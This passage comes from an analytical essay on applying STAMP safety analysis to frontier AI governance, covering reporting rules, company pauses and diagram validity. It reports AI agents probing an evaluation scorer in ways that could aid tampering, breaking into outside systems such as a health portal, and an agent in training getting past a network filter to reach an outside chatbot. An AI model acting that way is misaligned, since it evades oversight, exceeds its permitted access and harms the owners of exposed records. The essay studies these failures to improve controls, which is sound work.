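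The diagrams did cover part of the danger. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The scorer provides feedback about the agents by marking their work. *Engineering a Safer World* names tampered evaluations as a way for an AI to hide its behavior from the company that runs it, and one of the hazards in the developer analysis is that the evaluated system influences the criteria for judging it. Learning how a scorer works is not tampering, but it would help an agent tamper with it later. These warnings would have led an analyst to monitor the evaluation feedback, but probably not another company's servers.

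California's reporting duty might not have brought either incident to the state's attention. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. The term covers deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round its controls. Opening files on a health portal doesn't clearly fit any of these. If it did, the deadline would depend on when in August OpenAI found out. A report on 10 September would be on time only if the discovery was on 26 August or later. The report would also go to California's Office of Emergency Services, although the files belonged to Australia.

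Cyber incident reporting had this problem before AI did. Khan points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and that four years later there is still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. An arrow labelled "incident reports" therefore needs a definition beside it, which readers can test by checking whether it would have covered the last important incident.

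Two incidents at one company are a small sample, and somebody eventually discovered both. Kroll and colleagues explain that this limits any study of risk reduction, because an accident proves that the controls failed, but a period without known accidents doesn't prove that they worked. The test can show that a diagram lacks a link, but not that a diagram containing every link in the table is complete.

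### What OpenAI's pauses reveal about the power to stop

One of the main findings from the 21-row table is that company documents name somebody who can widen a model's use before an audit but nobody who must narrow it. OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face attack is relevant evidence, because the company stopped several kinds of work:

- On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at deployment, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.
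- OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.
- By 25 September, it had announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models.
- It shelved the public release of a model planned for October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

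Somebody at OpenAI evidently has the power to stop a great deal. At least for this company, that counts against the strongest reading of the finding, that nobody can reduce a model's use. The more careful version still holds, because Carlucci and colleagues allow that somebody may have this power without being disclosed, and the announcements don't identify an office that must order a pause, a threshold that triggers one, or the information the decision depends on.

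Press accounts disagree about what led to the September pause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked it to incidents during the summer. The order to pause came within five days if the filter incident triggered it, but took weeks if the summer incidents did. An outsider can't measure the delay in this loop without knowing which feedback prompted the order.

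The pauses also differ in what they restrict. Stopping a training run keeps a model from becoming more capable, and shelving a release keeps its use from expanding. Only the September announcement clearly narrowed the use of existing models, because it covered running them with tools. That makes it the best evidence that the authority missing from the documents exists in practice, but OpenAI used that authority at its own discretion and could decide differently next time.

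A company can reduce this discretion by committing itself in advance. Kroll and colleagues describe how large technology platforms do so for the reliability of their websites, through a discipline called site reliability engineering. Engineers and managers agree on an error budget, the amount of failure they will accept in a period. If a service must be available 99.9% of the time, its budget for 30 days is

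0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes

of downtime. Once the service has used this up, delaying new features becomes the expected response. Managers can usually override the delay, but doing so is deliberately costly and requires a review afterwards.

An AI company could set a similar rule for unauthorised access, under which one confirmed break-in suspends tool use until a named officer has examined the cause. The analogy is limited because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, reliability engineers accept "the right amount" of failure, while safety engineers try to avoid a defined loss altogether. The budget for breaking into other people's computers would therefore have to be zero. The arrangement also lasts only as long as the leadership supports it. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think the commitment has to come from outside, for example from regulation.

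### Would another analyst draw the same diagram?

An analyst who began with the Medicare files would probably not have drawn any of the published diagrams. Drawing the boundary around the company makes sense if the loss is stolen company code, but if the loss is exposure of other people's records, the boundary should include the owners of those records.

Carlucci and colleagues list several points at which judgement enters: choosing the losses, drawing the boundary, deciding what counts as a controller, and grouping the loss scenarios. They argue that all qualitative safety methods rely on judgement, and that these methods are meant to make judgements open to audit, not to remove them. This defence is reasonable for a full analysis with its losses, sources and tables, but weaker for a diagram copied into a slide, because the judgements no longer accompany it.

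Sourbut calls the selection of systems to model "an art" and doesn't claim much skill in it. His principle is to think up the chain, towards the institutions that oversee the people who oversee the AI. That would lead an analyst to regulators and courts, but not necessarily to Hugging Face, which had no authority over OpenAI.

It is possible to measure how much the choice of analyst matters. Two people could draw the same company separately and compare their lists of controllers. If one finds 15, the other finds 18, and 11 are on both lists, the overlap is

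11 / (15 + 18 − 11) = 50%

of all the controllers that either of them found. A low figure doesn't show who is right, but it identifies the boxes to argue about. The same calculation for missing links would be more useful still, since two analysts could disagree about many boxes and agree about the gaps. The numbers here are invented, and none of the four published diagrams comes with such a comparison.

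Relying on public documents is a separate source of error, because two analysts who read the same documents can agree and both be wrong. Carlucci and colleagues expected a shortage of information to be a serious obstacle, but found enough to draw a plausible control structure. They add that they covered only some of the unsafe control actions and requirements that a full application of the procedure would produce, and that a company could apply it to its own data.

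The Hugging Face attack shows that a plausible control structure can differ greatly from the real one. Public descriptions of isolated test environments would lead an analyst to draw isolated agents. Nobody had planned the message board, so no document about intended controls would have revealed it. An analyst needs logs, interviews or evidence from an accident to see where practice has departed from the plan.

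Language models are another possible source of error. Carlucci and colleagues used them to generate loss scenarios for the STPA and sort these into types, to help check the STECA findings against the sources, and to suggest links and patterns for the FRAM analysis. They reviewed the STECA output by hand. They concede that the models can skew which scenarios people consider and don't guarantee coverage, so they ask readers to treat the scenarios and patterns as candidates.

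A human reviewer can delete a scenario that makes no sense, but will find it much harder to notice one that the model never proposed. The sorting step can also lose a rare scenario by grouping it under a common type. One check that takes little work would be to repeat the procedure with a different model and have an engineer write scenarios for a few control actions before seeing either list. Scenarios that only the engineer found would give some idea of what the models leave out.

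Leaving out severity estimates is the easiest of these choices to defend, because estimates based on public documents would give what Carlucci and colleagues call "a false impression of quantitative grounding". But failures can be ranked without probabilities. A company could start with failures that have irreversible effects, then take those in which harm spreads faster than existing controls can respond. Incident reports can add a little more, since the events of 2026 show that agents at least occasionally break into outside systems.

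### Drawing the map with other people

Another response to disagreement between analysts is to involve people who know different parts of the system. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, the August 2026 study of a Dutch city's welfare tool, describes the procedure in enough detail for others to copy. The tool, Avola, applies the written rules on benefits and recommends a decision to a caseworker. The city describes it in a public register of algorithms.

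The research team interviewed the city's staff, read the register and some internal documents, and then drew a draft map. They added a few components that the register didn't mention, to prompt participants to think about what else was missing. City staff attended one three-hour workshop, and staff from an ombudsman's office and from civil society groups attended another. Each person received the draft on a large sheet of paper with 11 questions, and spent 40 minutes correcting it alone before discussing it with the group for another 40. Six of the eight participants annotated maps. The researchers merged these into one, with colours showing which group had added what, and carried out the STPA themselves.

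What people added reflected their jobs. City staff filled in the political levels. They explained that the aldermen commission both the tool and the register, and rely on the risk assessments when deciding whether to approve a system. The civil society groups added routes for complaints, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked whether the risk assessments still applied to the version of the software in use, and who the private company that built it was accountable to.

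The ombudsman's staff added the least. One explained that their work starts from the human interest, which is "a completely different way of thinking" from a systems view. Another noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. But one of them also suggested that the tool might rely on out-of-date personal data, and the team used this to build a loss scenario in which the data check fails, the caseworker trusts the tool because it "implements the law", and somebody loses benefits they are entitled to.

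The study doesn't measure how much independent analysts disagree, because everybody began with the same draft. Participants may have accepted a box because it was already on the paper. The procedure gave more people a say in what went on the map, but the researchers decided how to combine the maps into the final version. Neither the tool's developers nor people who claim benefits took part.

For frontier AI, the equivalent workshop might include a company engineer, a regulator and a cloud provider. Given the incidents of 2026, it should probably also include someone who runs a website that agents visit. That person would want to know whom to call if the developer's agent broke into their system, which none of the published diagrams shows. Getting companies to take part would be harder than it was in the Dutch city, where officials gave the researchers access to an internal assessment. That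 assessment contained no error rate for the tool, only the remark that errors were too marginal to count.

### Doubts about using STAMP for AI at all

A diagram could pass all these checks even if the method behind it is unsuitable. Kroll and colleagues support using STAMP for AI, but in *Unsafe at any AUC* they list several doubts they consider unresolved.

One open question is whether STPA works for systems that learn. Engineers specify an ordinary program by writing down what it must do, whereas a model acquires much of its behaviour from examples. An analyst can trace the Mars Polar Lander's failure to a missing requirement, but when a model fails, there may be no line in its specification to correct. The published diagrams avoid some of this difficulty by placing most controls around the model, in permissions, monitors and people. Carlucci and colleagues report that STPA and STECA needed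 little adaptation. Their experience suggests that the method can describe an organisation that uses AI, but it is weaker evidence that STPA can explain why a model behaves as it does.

STPA may also be poorly suited to social and ethical harms. To analyse unfair treatment, for example, someone has to define it as a loss and identify a system state that leads to it. The definition may leave out what the affected people care about most. The Dutch ombudsman's staff had much the same reservation. One partial remedy is to let the affected people help define the losses, but the Dutch team asked its participants only to work on the map.

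Kroll and colleagues also worry about false confidence. An analysis is valid only for the part of the system it covers, and the more detailed that coverage is, the more easily people will mistake a completed analysis for a safe system. The developer diagram, for example, stops at the company's own code, so a company could fix every unsafe control action on its list and still have agents breaking into another company. Adding detail within the diagram would make this omission harder to notice.

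Researchers have long disagreed about whether extra controls help. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are normal in complex systems, which implies that another safeguard may add complexity and therefore risk. Researchers who study unusually reliable organisations are more optimistic about added checks. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson, who accepts new controls if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. A redesign that removes the hazard is better still, since it reduces both risk and complexity.

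After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI could add a monitor that reads messages between agents, but this would send more alerts to reviewers who already see only a fraction of the cases. It could instead run such evaluations on machines with no outside connection, leaving no route to another company's servers. However, the agents were already supposed to be isolated from one another, so someone would have to test that the route is really gone before counting the hazard as removed.

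Kroll and colleagues also attach a condition to their support for STAMP that users of these diagrams may not share. They reject talk of risk from AI as a disaster in itself, or from hypothetical future inventions, because they think it distracts from harms that real systems already cause. Sourbut uses the same theory to study how people could permanently lose control of AI. They disagree about which losses deserve attention, and STAMP can't settle this because someone has to choose the losses before the method begins.
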